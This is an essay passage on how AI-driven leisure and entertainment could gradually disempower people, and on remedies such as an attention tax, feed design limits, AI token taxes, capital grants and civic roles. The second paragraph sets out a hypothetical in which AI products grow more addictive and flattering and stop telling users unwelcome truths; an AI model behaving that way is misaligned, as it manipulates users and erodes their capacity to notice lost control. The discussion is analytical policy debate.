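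Whether leisure would disempower people depends largely on how easy the harm is to see. When a man forgets to eat because of a game, his friends see it as a warning. But they may envy a man who has a basic income, a clean flat and a game he loves, and they won't see that he has lost influence over the town budget.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticizing. In that case, companies sell AI that gradually becomes more addictive and flattering, and customers abandon any product that tells them unwelcome truths. By the time people have lost control, few have an AI system that would warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely, because people need AI to be truthful about things they can check.

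### Taxes, limits and other remedies

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment as a whole. The leisure route is easier to obstruct, though a measure may keep people at work without preserving their power, or preserve their power without keeping them at work.

Kortina and Patel propose a tax on attention. Media companies would pay 12 percent of the minimum wage for every hour people spend on their products, or 87 cents at the American federal minimum of $7.25. Companies would either charge advertisers more or charge users by the hour. Suppose a man would spend 14 more hours a week on screens if he turned down a 40-hour job. If users bore the whole tax, staying at home would cost him about $12 more a week, or 30 cents for each hour of the job. That is 2.5 percent of a $12 hourly wage, which is enough to offset a decade of improvement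 in games.

The tax would therefore affect the decision to withdraw if companies passed it on. But it would fall as heavily on news as on games, and as heavily on people relaxing after work as on people without jobs. The models of Rachel and of Greenwood and colleagues suggest that advertising already pays for too little entertainment, so the tax could make people worse off even while it kept them at work. It would also not help workers whom AI had replaced.

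Design limits, such as a feed that stops after an hour unless the user asks for more, help people who watch more than they mean to, as the time limits in the phone experiment did. They would do little for someone who has thought about it and prefers a game to a warehouse job, because that person would ask for more. Design limits could protect civic life better if they changed what people see rather than how long they watch. Turnout fell mainly where entertainment displaced political news, so requiring AI-made feeds to carry some local news would address the most likely cause. However, viewers could skip that news more easily than they could when there was only one television channel.

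Other proposals would make up for lost wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing the use of AI models soon, before governments lose the incentive to serve their citizens. Such a tax could pay for schools and benefits, but it would not restore people's leverage, because the government would depend on revenue from AI, as oil states depend on oil. An early law helps only if later governments can't easily change how they spend the money.

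Davidson suggests giving people capital instead. The state would tax AI, hand out the proceeds, and require everyone to invest the money and spend only the returns. A person with $200,000 invested at 5 percent would have $10,000 a year that no minister had to approve. People would depend less on the state, though they would still need courts to protect their investments. It would also be easier for them to stop working, since any income that doesn't require a job raises the lowest wage a person will accept. That may be acceptable if AI is going to replace most jobs anyway, but while employers still need people, it could speed up the withdrawal from work.

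Chan and colleagues recommend that societies offer alternatives to jobs, including volunteering and formal civic roles. How much influence these roles give people depends largely on what they allow people to do. The villagers on Java who attended road meetings could replace a supplier or ask for an audit. A paid seat on a committee with similar powers would give someone who no longer works a reason to attend and officials a reason to listen.
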